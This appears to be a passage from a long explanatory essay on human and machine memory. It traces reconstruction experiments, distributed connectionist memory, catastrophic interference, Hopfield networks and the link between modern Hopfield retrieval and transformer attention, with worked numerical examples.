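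Reconstruction can also produce accurate recall. In 2014 Wagoner and Alex Gillespie asked pairs of people to remember the story together, so that the researchers could hear how the recollection took shape. One man said that two men were hunting. His partner objected that they were looking for seals, and the first man then correctly said that they were hunting seals. Other participants added that the hero was himself a ghost, an idea Wagoner and Gillespie suspect came from films such as *The Sixth Sense*.

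Brewer and Nakamura explain why errors in recall do not show that memory traces are absent. Under what they call the pure reconstructive theory, a visit to an office changes a person's general idea of offices but leaves no record of that particular office. The theory explains why someone might recall books that were not there, but not how someone could remember that the typewriter was an Underwood or that one chair was plastic, because general knowledge of offices does not include these details. Brewer and Nakamura therefore favour partial reconstruction, in which recall combines general knowledge, or a schema, with information specific to the occasion. Bartlett defended the pure theory in his general statements but often relied on the partial one to explain his results. Ost and Costall make a similar point with Ulric Neisser's comparison of remembering to rebuilding a dinosaur, which still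 requires a few bones.

### Memory as lossy compression

On one view, memory resembles lossy compression, which shrinks a file by permanently discarding some of its content, as a JPEG does with fine detail in a photograph. On this view, people keep only part of what they experience, and tend to keep what is likely to be useful. Ost and Costall note that for an animal dealing with its surroundings, the essence of a situation matters more than incidental details.

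Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, makes this precise. Let *x* be what happened, *x̂* what the person recalls and *d* the cost of the difference between them. With room for at most *R* bits of information, the best memory solves

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(x;\hat{x}) \le R$$

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and *I* measures how much the recalled version reveals about the original. If confusing seal hunting with fishing matters very little to a reader, limited room is best used to keep some other detail.

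De Cheveigné (2026), in *Graceful forgetting*, thinks that this does not fully describe memory, because new experiences keep arriving and have to share space with the old ones. He compares memory to a diary with a limit of 1,000 words that its owner has to rewrite every day. In his framework, memory consists of something like statistics, which it repeatedly summarises to make room. Suppose someone keeps only the average temperature of a period and the number of days in it. She can combine two periods without going back to the daily figures:

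$$m = \frac{n_1 m_1 + n_2 m_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Four days averaging 10 degrees and six days averaging 20 thus become ten days averaging 16. This summary is the same as if she had calculated it from all ten temperatures, but she can no longer recover any of them. If someone asks about the third day, she can only give a typical temperature. De Cheveigné also allows more detailed summaries, including time series and counts of each kind of event.

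Memories summarised in different ways are hard to compare directly. De Cheveigné proposes treating each as a probability distribution and measuring how far one departs from the other:

$$D(A \parallel B) = \sum_x A(x)\,\log\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}$$

Suppose *A* summarises a town where it rained every day and *B* one where it rained on half the days. Then *D*(*A* ∥ *B*) is log 2, or about 0.69, because constant rain is only somewhat surprising given *B*. *D*(*B* ∥ *A*) is infinite, because a dry day has zero probability under *A*. De Cheveigné suggests that this asymmetry may be real, since the present can be surprising given the past even when the past is not surprising given the present.

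The framework describes what a memory with limited space would need to do, but does not establish that brains do it. De Cheveigné also takes seriously the possibility that the brain keeps far more than people can recall. Forgetting could mean losing access to a trace that still exists, and estimates of the brain's capacity vary too widely to rule this out. He argues for summarising partly for other reasons, such as the difficulty of searching an enormous store and the declining relevance of old information.

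### From events and texts to facts

Most of these experiments concern events or texts that people encountered only once or twice, whereas the question about neural networks concerns facts. The difference is clearest in the word-list experiments, where every student already knew the word "sleep" and could be mistaken only about whether it had been on a particular list. Nobody can make this kind of mistake about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, because it doesn't matter when or where someone learned a fact.

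People encounter well-known facts far more often than Bartlett's readers encountered his story. Bartlett thought that frequent repetition in stable conditions leads to rote recall, in which a person repeats the same sequence. Recalling the capital of France may therefore be more like reciting a nursery rhyme than like retelling "The War of the Ghosts".

Samiei and colleagues doubt that sharp boundaries separate memory for events, memory for facts and schemas, and prefer to place them on a range from detailed to abstract. They extend this idea to language models, comparing false answers that fit a model's earlier training with the way people alter new information to fit a schema. These behaviours are similar, but different mechanisms could produce them.

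How much reconstruction can contribute also depends on the fact being recalled. People can use general knowledge to guess that an office contains books, or that someone called Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. But once Bartlett's readers had forgotten the name Egulac, they had no way to work out that the two young men came from there. A person who correctly gives an arbitrary name, date or number must have retained some information that distinguishes it from the alternatives, unless they made a lucky guess.

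## Distributed memory in connectionist models

Someone who remembers the name Egulac must have stored information that distinguishes it from other names, but that information need not have its own location. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists explored how a memory can be distributed over shared weights in connectionist networks, which consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. The smallest of these networks have so few weights that one can follow each of them and work out what storing an item changes.

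The easiest way to represent things in a connectionist network is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

### Two answers in one matrix

The simplest distributed memory is a single matrix of weights. Suppose the cue for Angela Merkel's mother tongue is the vector *a*, the cue for Catherine Deneuve's is *b*, and the answers "German" and "French" are *g* and *f*:

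$$a = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5) \qquad b = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$$

$$g = (1,\ 1) \qquad f = (1,\ -1)$$

To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of the answer by every entry of the cue. The resulting table is called the outer product, and it is the change that this pair makes to the weights. Adding the two tables gives the whole memory:

$$W = g a^\top + f b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

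Multiplying *W* by a cue recalls the answer. Merkel's cue gives (1, 1), which stands for German, and Deneuve's gives (1, −1), which stands for French. Both answers are exact, although both pairs contributed to every weight, including the zeros, each of which is the sum of 0.5 from one pair and −0.5 from the other.

Recall is exact here because the cues are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and summing gives zero. For any set of cues *c* of length one, with answers *r*, the output for cue *k* is

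$$W c_k = r_k + \sum_{j \neq k} (c_j \cdot c_k)\, r_j$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other stored answers, each weighted by how much its cue overlaps with the current cue.

Now suppose Deneuve's cue is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which has an overlap of 0.5 with Merkel's. With both pairs stored again, Merkel's cue gives (1.5, 0.5), or German plus half of French. A readout that used only the signs would still produce German. Adding two more French speakers whose cues overlap with Merkel's to the same degree changes the output for her cue to (2.5, −0.5), whose signs match French. The answer is now wrong, even though the matrix still contains Merkel's pair at full strength.

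Anyone who knows that pair can subtract its outer product and leave everything else unchanged, so the item is separable in principle. But the matrix alone doesn't show which pairs went into it. Storing the answer (1, 0) with the cue (1, 1, 0, 0), and (0, 1) with (0, 0, 1, 1), would have produced the same first matrix.

A network can reduce interference by learning from its errors. Suppose it has stored only Merkel's pair. Deneuve's overlapping cue then gives (0.5, 0.5), and the network stores the correction needed to produce French, (0.5, −1.5). Deneuve's answer is now exact, but Merkel's has shifted to (1.25, 0.25). Correcting Merkel's answer disturbs Deneuve's, but each correction introduces half as much error as the one before, so alternating between the two soon makes both almost exact. The correction stored for Deneuve therefore depends on what the network had already learned about Merkel.

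### Overlaid traces: the 1985 model

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, used this kind of error correction to address a dispute in psychology. Some researchers thought that people who see many examples of a category store a prototype, a sort of average example. Others thought that people store each example separately and combine them when needed. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that memory combines the examples as it stores them, by overlaying their traces on the same connections.

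Their model is a group of units, each connected to all the others, with activations between −1 and +1. An input pattern pushes some units up and others down, and the units influence one another over 50 cycles until the activity settles. The network then changes each weight according to the delta rule:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = S\,(e_i - n_i)\,a_j$$

Here *e* is the input that unit *i* receives from outside, *n* is the input it receives from the other units, *a* is the activation of unit *j*, and *S* sets the size of the change. The rule brings *n* closer to *e*, so that when only part of the pattern later arrives from outside, input from the other units supplies the rest. The memory trace of an event is the whole set of weight changes it causes.

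A network of eight units learned two very dissimilar patterns one after the other, and learning the second did not affect its response to the first. McClelland and Rumelhart then used a network of 24 units to simulate a boy who sees 50 dogs, each only once and each with a different name. Sixteen units represented a dog's appearance and eight its name. They made each dog by flipping each visual feature of a prototype with a probability of 20%. The network never received the prototype, but it came to respond more strongly to the prototype than to any of the distorted versions, and could complete it from a part. It did not learn to connect the prototype with any one name.

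The same kind of network can also store memories of individual dogs. In another simulation, the boy repeatedly meets his neighbour's dog Rover and his grandmother's dog Fido, and sees various dogs in the park that his father calls "dog". After 50 rounds of learning, the network recalled Rover's appearance when given the name "Rover", Fido's when given "Fido", and the prototype when given "dog". It also produced the right name for each appearance, even though Rover differed from the prototype in only one visual feature. A different network, which had learned about dogs and cats, produced a blend when given a fragment that fitted both.

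McClelland and Rumelhart also simulated experiments by Bruce Whittlesea, who had people copy out strings of letters and later identify similar strings shown briefly. Whenever people did better on one kind of string than another within an experiment, the model did too. Both did better on the studied strings than on the prototype when there were few studied strings and they were very different from the prototype. The model did better on the prototype when the studied strings were close to it or there were many different ones.

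These results show that overlaid traces can preserve individual items, but they don't show that human memory works this way. McClelland and Rumelhart acknowledge that models with separate traces would make the same predictions in most of their simulations. They also chose the patterns by hand, and how much the patterns overlap affects whether the prototype or an individual example dominates. They say that convincing evidence that people store experiences separately would refute their model.

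The model may also explain how a fact can lose its connection to the occasion on which someone learned it. If a person meets the same statement in many contexts, the weight changes for the statement accumulate while those for the contexts largely cancel out. McClelland and Rumelhart propose that memory for facts may be just what remains when many traces of events overlap.

### The argument of 1986

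A year later, Hinton and colleagues drew a general conclusion about memory from networks of this kind. Their argument has five steps:

1. Different items are different patterns of activity over the same units.
2. To store an item, the network changes its connections so that the item's pattern becomes stable. The units will then settle into that pattern when a cue activates part of it.
3. When the pattern is not active, the network holds no copy of it. In their words, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". Each connection also helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where a particular one is.
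4. Recall therefore has to re-create the pattern, and the network does this by settling into a stable pattern that fits the cue well.
5. A pattern can be stable even if it has never occurred before, because the changes that stored several other patterns can combine to make it stable.

In a distributed memory, recall works the same way whether or not the recalled pattern ever occurred. Hinton and colleagues conclude that there is "no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction", and they cite Bartlett's work as evidence that human memory also blurs the two.

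Hinton and colleagues support the fourth step by describing the connections as a very large set of plausible inference rules. Each unit stands for a small feature of an item, and each connection stands for a guess about one feature given another. Any pattern will fit some of these guesses and violate others, and a stable pattern violates them less than any similar pattern. This lets people recall something from a partial description, even one that is partly wrong. Guaranteeing that a network will settle into the best fit is harder, and for this they turn to statistical mechanics and to work by John Hopfield.

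Hinton and colleagues still distinguish genuine memories from confabulations. They call a pattern a genuine memory if it is stable because the network changed its connections when that pattern occurred before, and a confabulation if it is stable because of changes the network made to store several different patterns. By this standard, Rover's appearance is a genuine memory in the 1985 model, and the prototype dog that the boy never saw is a confabulation. The difference is in how the weights were formed, and they say that the person remembering may be unable to detect it. Their criterion closely resembles the test of causal dependence.

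### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

Hinton and colleagues use an example about apes to show why a network might produce facts that nobody taught it. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. In a network with a separate unit for each animal, changing the chimpanzee's connections would not affect the gorilla's. In a distributed network, similar patterns of activity represent the two animals, so changing what the network associates with one also changes what it associates with the other.

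Suppose that half of the units active for "chimpanzee" are active for all apes, and the other half are active only for chimpanzees. Learning that chimpanzees like onions strengthens the connections from both halves to "likes onions", so the pattern for "gorilla" now activates "likes onions" about half as strongly as the pattern for "chimpanzee" does. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it weakens the connections from the units that all apes share. The pattern for "gorilla" then activates "likes onions" less, while the pattern for "chimpanzee" still activates it through the units specific to chimpanzees.

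This is the same effect that turned Merkel's answer into French. Hinton and colleagues point out that people call it interference when the items are unrelated and generalisation when it helps. Orthogonal patterns would remove both, so a network that can make a sensible guess about gorillas also risks giving wrong answers about them, and you can't tell from its answer whether it learned anything about gorillas and onions.

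### "No possibility of retrieving a specific memory"

In *Memory as a Constructive Process* (around 2010), McClelland wrote that his theory allows "no possibility of retrieving a specific memory", because a memory has no storage location of its own. What remains of an experience is spread over many connections that other experiences have also shaped. He argues that even remembering what a dog looks like on hearing the word "dog" is always constructive, because many past experiences influence the result.

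The conclusion is stronger than the one from 1986, which allowed some recalled patterns to count as genuine memories because of their history. This stronger conclusion doesn't follow from shared connections alone. In the first matrix above, both pairs contributed to every weight, but Deneuve's pair had no effect on Merkel's answer because its contributions cancelled out. How much other items influence an answer depends on how much their cues overlap with the cue being used and on how the network learned them. McClelland's claim is most plausible for knowledge such as what dogs look like, which people learn from many similar experiences.

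### Catastrophic interference

Overlap creates a problem when a network learns things one after another. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth round. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Roger Ratcliff independently found the same effect in several other networks.

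People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn new partners for the same nonsense syllables. People could still recall more than half of the original partners when they had almost stopped improving on the new ones. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost almost all of the first list before it got any item on the second list right.

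Training reduces the network's errors only on the examples it receives, so nothing keeps the weights suitable for the old ones. However, the weights can retain some trace of an answer that the network no longer gives. French describes work by Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg, who found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later researchers found cases where this did not happen.

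Making the patterns overlap less reduces interference. French did this by training networks so that only a few units were active for each item, but he notes that such networks tend to generalise less well. Interference is also close to its worst when the material is arbitrary pairings of words. French reports that networks suffer much less of it in highly regular domains, especially if they have already learned a random sample from the domain.

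A network can also avoid most of the damage if it keeps training on the old material while it learns the new. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) demonstrated this in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, using a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After the network had learned these facts, they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly.

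When trained only on the new facts about penguins, the network learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, while its answers about other birds became much worse. When trained on a mix of the new and old facts, a method called interleaved learning, the network learned more slowly but kept nearly everything it knew. Language models usually train on batches that mix many subjects, which is closer to interleaved learning.

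Interleaved learning also preserves useful generalisation. McClelland (1994), in *The Organization of Memory*, describes teaching the same network only that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. Its outputs then indicated that a sparrow can fly and has wings and feathers, but were uncertain about the sparrow's colour and whether it can sing. The canary and the robin, which the network had already learned, differ on those points.

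### A second store for single events

Interleaved learning cannot explain how someone learns a stranger's name at a party and still knows it the next day. McClelland and his co-authors proposed that the brain does this with two complementary learning systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which let it find what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, learns quickly and uses patterns that overlap much less.

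On their account, meeting the stranger produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex that represents the face, the name and the room. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of this pattern and binds its parts together through large changes in its own connections. When the face appears again, it activates part of the hippocampal pattern. The hippocampus fills in the rest and sends signals back that re-create the original activity in the neocortex, including the name. Each reactivation, whether during recall or sleep, changes the neocortex a little, until it can produce the name without the hippocampus.

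Much of the evidence comes from studies of brain damage. After a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from a patient known as HM, he could talk normally and remember his early life, but he didn't recognize a visitor who had left the room for a minute or two. He also forgot events from shortly before the operation. In rats and monkeys, memories are more likely to survive damage to this region if the damage happens long after learning, which suggests that memories gradually come to depend on other parts of the brain. Recordings from rats show that hippocampal cells active together while an animal explores tend to be active together when it later sleeps. In 1995, though, there was little direct evidence that this hippocampal activity reactivates patterns in the neocortex.

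The hippocampus also stores memories by changing connections, so it too could suffer from interference. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that far fewer of its cells are active at once than in the neocortex, so the patterns for different experiences overlap less. They call this pattern separation. It resembles using nearly orthogonal cues in the matrix, where items share weights but hardly affect one another's answers.

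This second store weakens the claim that no specific memory can be retrieved. It keeps a lasting trace of a single event, mostly separate from other traces, so it largely meets the tests of persistence and separability. Recall from it still involves reconstruction, because the hippocampus completes a compressed pattern and the neocortex adds previously learned knowledge. HM's case shows that someone can lose one store and keep much of what is in the other, but it does not show that anyone could remove a single memory.

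McClelland and colleagues apply the theory to facts with the example of someone who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon at a grandfather's 70th birthday party. At first, the hippocampus binds Armstrong's words to the party. If the person later recalls the words in many other settings, the neocortex gradually learns them but keeps no reliable memory of where they were first heard. A familiar fact therefore ends up in the neocortex, the system whose patterns overlap most and where other knowledge is most likely to influence the answer.

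## Pattern completion in Hopfield networks and in attention

Pattern completion means recovering a whole pattern from a partial or damaged one, as the hippocampus is thought to do when a face brings back a name. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) showed how a network of simple units can do this. A much later version of the Hopfield network uses nearly the same formula as attention in transformers, so some researchers describe attention as a kind of memory retrieval.

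Hopfield was interested in content-addressable memory, which retrieves an item from part of its content rather than from its location. His example is a reference to a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier. Such a memory could return the whole reference given only "Wannier" and the year, and an ideal one could do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

### The 1982 network

Each unit in the network has one of two values, written here as +1 and −1. Every unit connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. The network stores patterns by adding up their outer products, like the matrix memories of the 1970s. If $\xi_i^\mu$ is the value of unit *i* in pattern *μ*, the weight between units *i* and *j* is

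$$w_{ij} = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu\, \xi_j^\mu \qquad (i \neq j)$$

Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight between two units that agree in it, and subtracts 1 if they differ.

Recall begins with the units set to the values of the cue. The units then update one at a time. Unit *i* adds up its input from the others,

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_j$$

and takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. This continues until no unit changes.

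Hopfield proved that the process has to stop by defining an energy for every state of the network:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

The term "energy" comes from the physics of magnets. When unit *i* changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, the energy changes by $-(s_i' - s_i)\,h_i$. A unit changes only to match the sign of its input $h_i$, so each change lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it eventually reaches one in which no single change would lower the energy.

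*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains that the proof requires the weights between units to be the same in both directions and the units to update one at a time. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever. The proof guarantees that the network will come to rest, but not that it will do so in the memory the cue came from.

The network differs from the purely linear memory of the previous section because each unit can take only two values. Given a cue that is 60% one stored cue and 40% another, a linear memory returns the two answers mixed in the same proportions. According to Hopfield, his network will very probably return only the answer for the stronger cue.

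### Three patterns in eight units

Suppose a network of eight units stores three patterns:

- A: ++++−−−−
- B: ++−−++−−
- C: +−+−+−+−

Units 1 and 2 agree in A and B but differ in C, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three, so their weight is −3.

Suppose the network starts from a copy of A with the first unit flipped, −+++−−−−, and its units are updated in order from the first. The inputs to unit 1 from units 2 to 8 are 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5, so unit 1 changes to +1 and the network returns to pattern A. Every other unit then receives an input of 5 in the direction of its present value, so nothing else changes. The energy has fallen from −10 to −20.

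Larger networks can repair much more damage. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in a 400-unit network and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, and the network recovered it exactly.

Subtracting A's outer product from the weights leaves B and C stable, but not A. Recall of A thus passes all four tests of retrieval, at least when the cue contains only part of A. The network had a lasting state for A, that state could be removed separately, the network recalls A because it learned A, and the missing detail comes from A's own contribution to the weights.

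### A stable pattern that nobody stored

The network also stays in the state +++−+−−−, which was never stored. Each unit has the value that it has in at least two of A, B and C. The input to unit 2 is only 1, compared with 5 in a stored pattern, but every unit's input still has the same sign as its value, so no unit changes.

Physicists call such states spurious. In this small network they outnumber the memories. Of its 256 possible states, 14 are stable. Three are the stored patterns, three are those patterns with every sign reversed, and the other eight are mixtures like the one above.

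A cue with only one wrong unit can lead to the mixture. Flipping the fifth unit of A instead of the first gives +++++−−−. Units 1 to 3 stay the same. Unit 4 then receives an input of −1 and changes to −1, which produces the mixture before unit 5 updates. If unit 5 had updated first, the network would have recovered A.

In Hopfield's simulations, a network of 30 units stored five random patterns and started from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

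The network reaches a spurious state in the same way as a memory, and stays there just as firmly. The eight final values don't show that A was stored and the mixture was not. By the criterion of Hinton and colleagues, A is a genuine memory and the mixture is a confabulation. The mixture also shows that persistence is not enough for retrieval. It was a stable state before any cue arrived, but it fails the test of causal dependence because the network never learned it, and the test of separability because it has no contribution of its own to the weights that could be subtracted.

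Energy can distinguish invented patterns from stored ones only if the stored patterns are unrelated. The mixture has an energy of −12, well above the −20 of the stored patterns, and Dehghani gives a similar result for mixtures of three random patterns in large networks. But if a large network stores 50 distorted versions of one prototype, each made by flipping a random 20% of its units, the prototype's energy will be about two and a half times as far below zero as that of any stored version. Judging by energy would then favour the prototype, which was never stored, much as McClelland and Rumelhart's network responded most strongly to a dog that was not in its training data.

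Hopfield also describes a recall that is partly genuine. Suppose certain units tend to go together in the stored patterns, and the network then stores a new pattern that gives values to only some of the units. When it recalls the new pattern, it fills in the remaining units according to the average correlations between units in the older patterns. The students who remembered books in an office that had none may have filled a gap in a similar way.

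### How many patterns fit

When the network is in a stored pattern, each unit receives input from that pattern, which supports its present value, and input from all the other patterns, which is effectively noise if they are random. The more patterns there are, the stronger the noise. If *α* is the number of patterns per unit, the share of units that receive an input of the wrong sign is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)$$

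where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 0.05 patterns per unit, this is about four units in a million. At 0.138, it is about four in a thousand.

A unit that changes to the wrong value also sends the wrong input to all the others. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, accounted for this feedback and found that a very large network can recall up to about 0.14 patterns per unit. The more exact figure is 0.138, so a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns.

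Recall fails abruptly beyond that point. Just below the limit, the equations Dehghani gives imply that a recalled pattern has only about 1.6% of its units wrong. Just above it, the stable state near the stored pattern no longer exists. The network still has a great many stable states, but they no longer identify the stored patterns. All the memories become unusable at once, not just the most recent ones. Hopfield found that capping each weight at a small maximum size prevents this, because new patterns then gradually overwrite old ones.

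The weights of an overloaded Hopfield network can hold enough information to recognise a stored pattern but not enough to recall it. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, far too many for any of them to be stable. He could still usually tell a stored pattern from an unfamiliar one, because the network initially changed more units when it started from the unfamiliar one.

The figure of 0.138 also depends on what counts as successful recall. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) gives the limits for recall without any errors. In a network of *N* units, a given stored pattern is almost certain to be perfectly stable if there are fewer than *N*/(2 ln *N*) patterns, and all the patterns are almost certain to be perfectly stable if there are fewer than *N*/(4 ln *N*). For 1,000 units, these limits are about 72 and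 36 patterns.

All these limits assume random patterns. The network above held three patterns in eight units, or 0.375 per unit, because the patterns were chosen to be orthogonal. A network can hold fewer patterns if they are similar. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and varied how much two of them differed. Both were usually stable if they differed in 30 units, but they often merged into one if they differed in 10. Facts about related people or places are likely to have similar representations, so a limit for random patterns is of little use for estimating how many of these facts a network could keep distinct.

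### Steeper energies

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity to the shape of the energy. The overlap between a state and a stored pattern is the number of units in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. Apart from a constant, the energy of the 1982 network is proportional to minus the sum of the squared overlaps. Squares grow slowly enough for several half-matching patterns to count for more than one good match. Krotov and Hopfield therefore replaced the square with a general function *F*:

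$$E = -\sum_\mu F(\xi^\mu \cdot s)$$

Each unit now takes whichever value makes the sum of *F* larger. With $F(x) = x^2$, this is the original network. The table shows what happens to the eight-unit example when $F(x) = x^3$.

| State | Overlaps with A, B and C | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 0 | 64 | 512 |
| A with unit 5 flipped | 6, 2, 2 | 44 | 232 |
| Mixture of A, B and C | 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 192 |

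Starting from the damaged copy of A, the original network flips unit 4 because this raises the sum of squares from 44 to 48. The same flip would lower the sum of cubes from 232 to 192, so a network that uses cubes does not make it. That network then corrects unit 5 and recovers A. The mixture is also no longer stable with cubes. If the network starts there and updates its units in order, it flips units 2 and 7 and ends in C.

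With $F(x) = x^n$, the number of patterns a network can hold grows in proportion to $N^{n-1}$. For $N = 1{,}000$ units and recall without errors, Krotov and Hopfield's formula gives about 24,000 patterns when $n = 3$, compared with 72 when $n = 2$. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) gives the general rule that more memories fit when the energy peaks more sharply around each one.

Demircigil and colleagues used $F(x) = e^x$ and proved that the number of stored patterns can then grow exponentially with the number of units. A network of $N$ units can store up to about $e^{0.184N}$ patterns and still correct a cue in which 10% of the units are wrong, updating each unit only once. For 100 units that comes to nearly 100 million patterns, but the proof concerns very large networks, so the figure is only a guide for one this small.

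The 1982 network adds each new pattern to the same fixed-size set of weights and doesn't need to keep the pattern itself. *Mnemosyne* (2023) points out that the exponential version, which has more capacity, has to store every pattern explicitly, and that the time it takes to compute the energy grows with the number of patterns. In the usual design, each pattern has its own hidden unit, so capacity cannot grow faster than the number of hidden units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this limit.

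In the usual design, one can delete a pattern by deleting its hidden unit, without knowing what the pattern was. This makes the network much closer to a database than the 1982 network was. It still finds items by their content, but the items no longer overlap in the weights.

### From the Hopfield update to attention

These networks have units with only two values, whereas transformers work with vectors of ordinary numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, adapted the exponential version to such vectors. Let the columns of a matrix *X* be the stored patterns $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and let *q* be the cue. Leaving out constants, their energy is

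$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot q} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q \cdot q$$

The first term is low when *q* matches a stored pattern well, and the number *β* sets how much the best match dominates. The second term keeps *q* from growing without limit. To find where the energy is flat, one takes its slope with respect to *q*:

$$\nabla E = q - X\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top q)$$

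The slope is zero when *q* equals the expression on the right. The update simply replaces *q* with that expression:

$$q_{\text{new}} = X\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top q)$$

In each update, the network compares the cue with every stored pattern, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges as the update is repeated. If a pattern is different enough from all the others, a single update usually gets very close to it.

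Attention does almost the same thing with its queries, keys and values. If the columns of *K* and *V* are the keys and values, and each key has *d* entries, the output for a query *q* is

$$V\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Setting *X* to *K* and *β* to $1/\sqrt{d}$ makes the two softmax terms identical. The only remaining difference is that the Hopfield update averages the keys, while attention averages the values. Ramsauer and colleagues remove this difference by multiplying the result of the update by another learned matrix, which turns the averaged keys into averaged values.

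### Fetching and blending with one formula

Suppose a cue's match scores with three stored patterns are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The shares depend on *β*:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share at *β* = 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Share at *β* = 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

At *β* = 10, the output is almost a copy of pattern 1, so the network has retrieved a stored item. At *β* = 1, the output is a blend in which pattern 1 has less than half the weight, and it may not resemble any stored pattern. The formula and the stored patterns are the same in both cases. In a transformer, the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ is fixed, but training can have the same effect as raising *β* by making the queries and keys longer, since multiplying the scores by ten is equivalent to multiplying *β* by ten.

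Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged:

- A global fixed point is close to the average of all the stored patterns. It occurs when no pattern stands out from the rest.
- A metastable state is close to the average of a group of similar patterns that differ from all the others.
- A single-pattern fixed point is close to one well-separated pattern.

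They then checked which of these best describes the attention heads of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each head, they found the smallest number of tokens whose shares add up to at least 0.90. In the table above, this number would be three at *β* = 1 and one at *β* = 10. Many heads in the early layers averaged over more than half of the text. The middle layers often had some heads that averaged over a large group of tokens and others that concentrated on very few, at most one in 32. In the last layers, most heads averaged over medium-sized groups. Overall, metastable states were the most common.

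In BERT, then, attention mostly blends content from several tokens and only sometimes retrieves it from a single one. But the counts measure how widely a head spreads its attention, not how much each token affects the model's answer. A head can also average over several tokens that carry the same information, in which case there is little distinct content to blend.

### What the equivalence leaves out

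The stored patterns in attention are keys and values, which are activations that last for only one run, not facts the model learned in training. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the patterns available to an attention head represent the words of the prompt. The head can fetch "German" from the position of "Merkel" only if an earlier layer has added that information there. The equivalence therefore describes how a model finds things in its prompt or in what it has computed so far, but it does not explain how the weights supplied "German". The learned matrices that produce the keys and values persist between runs and could also hold facts, but they are not among the stored patterns in the equivalence.

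A Hopfield network also repeats its update until it settles, while a layer of attention runs once. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model*, stress that the two are equivalent only if the network updates exactly once. The next layer does not continue the process, because its own matrices produce different keys. Its input is also different, because a transformer adds the output of attention to the existing vector instead of replacing it. For well-separated patterns, one update is nearly as good as many, but the BERT results suggest that patterns in real models are often not well separated.

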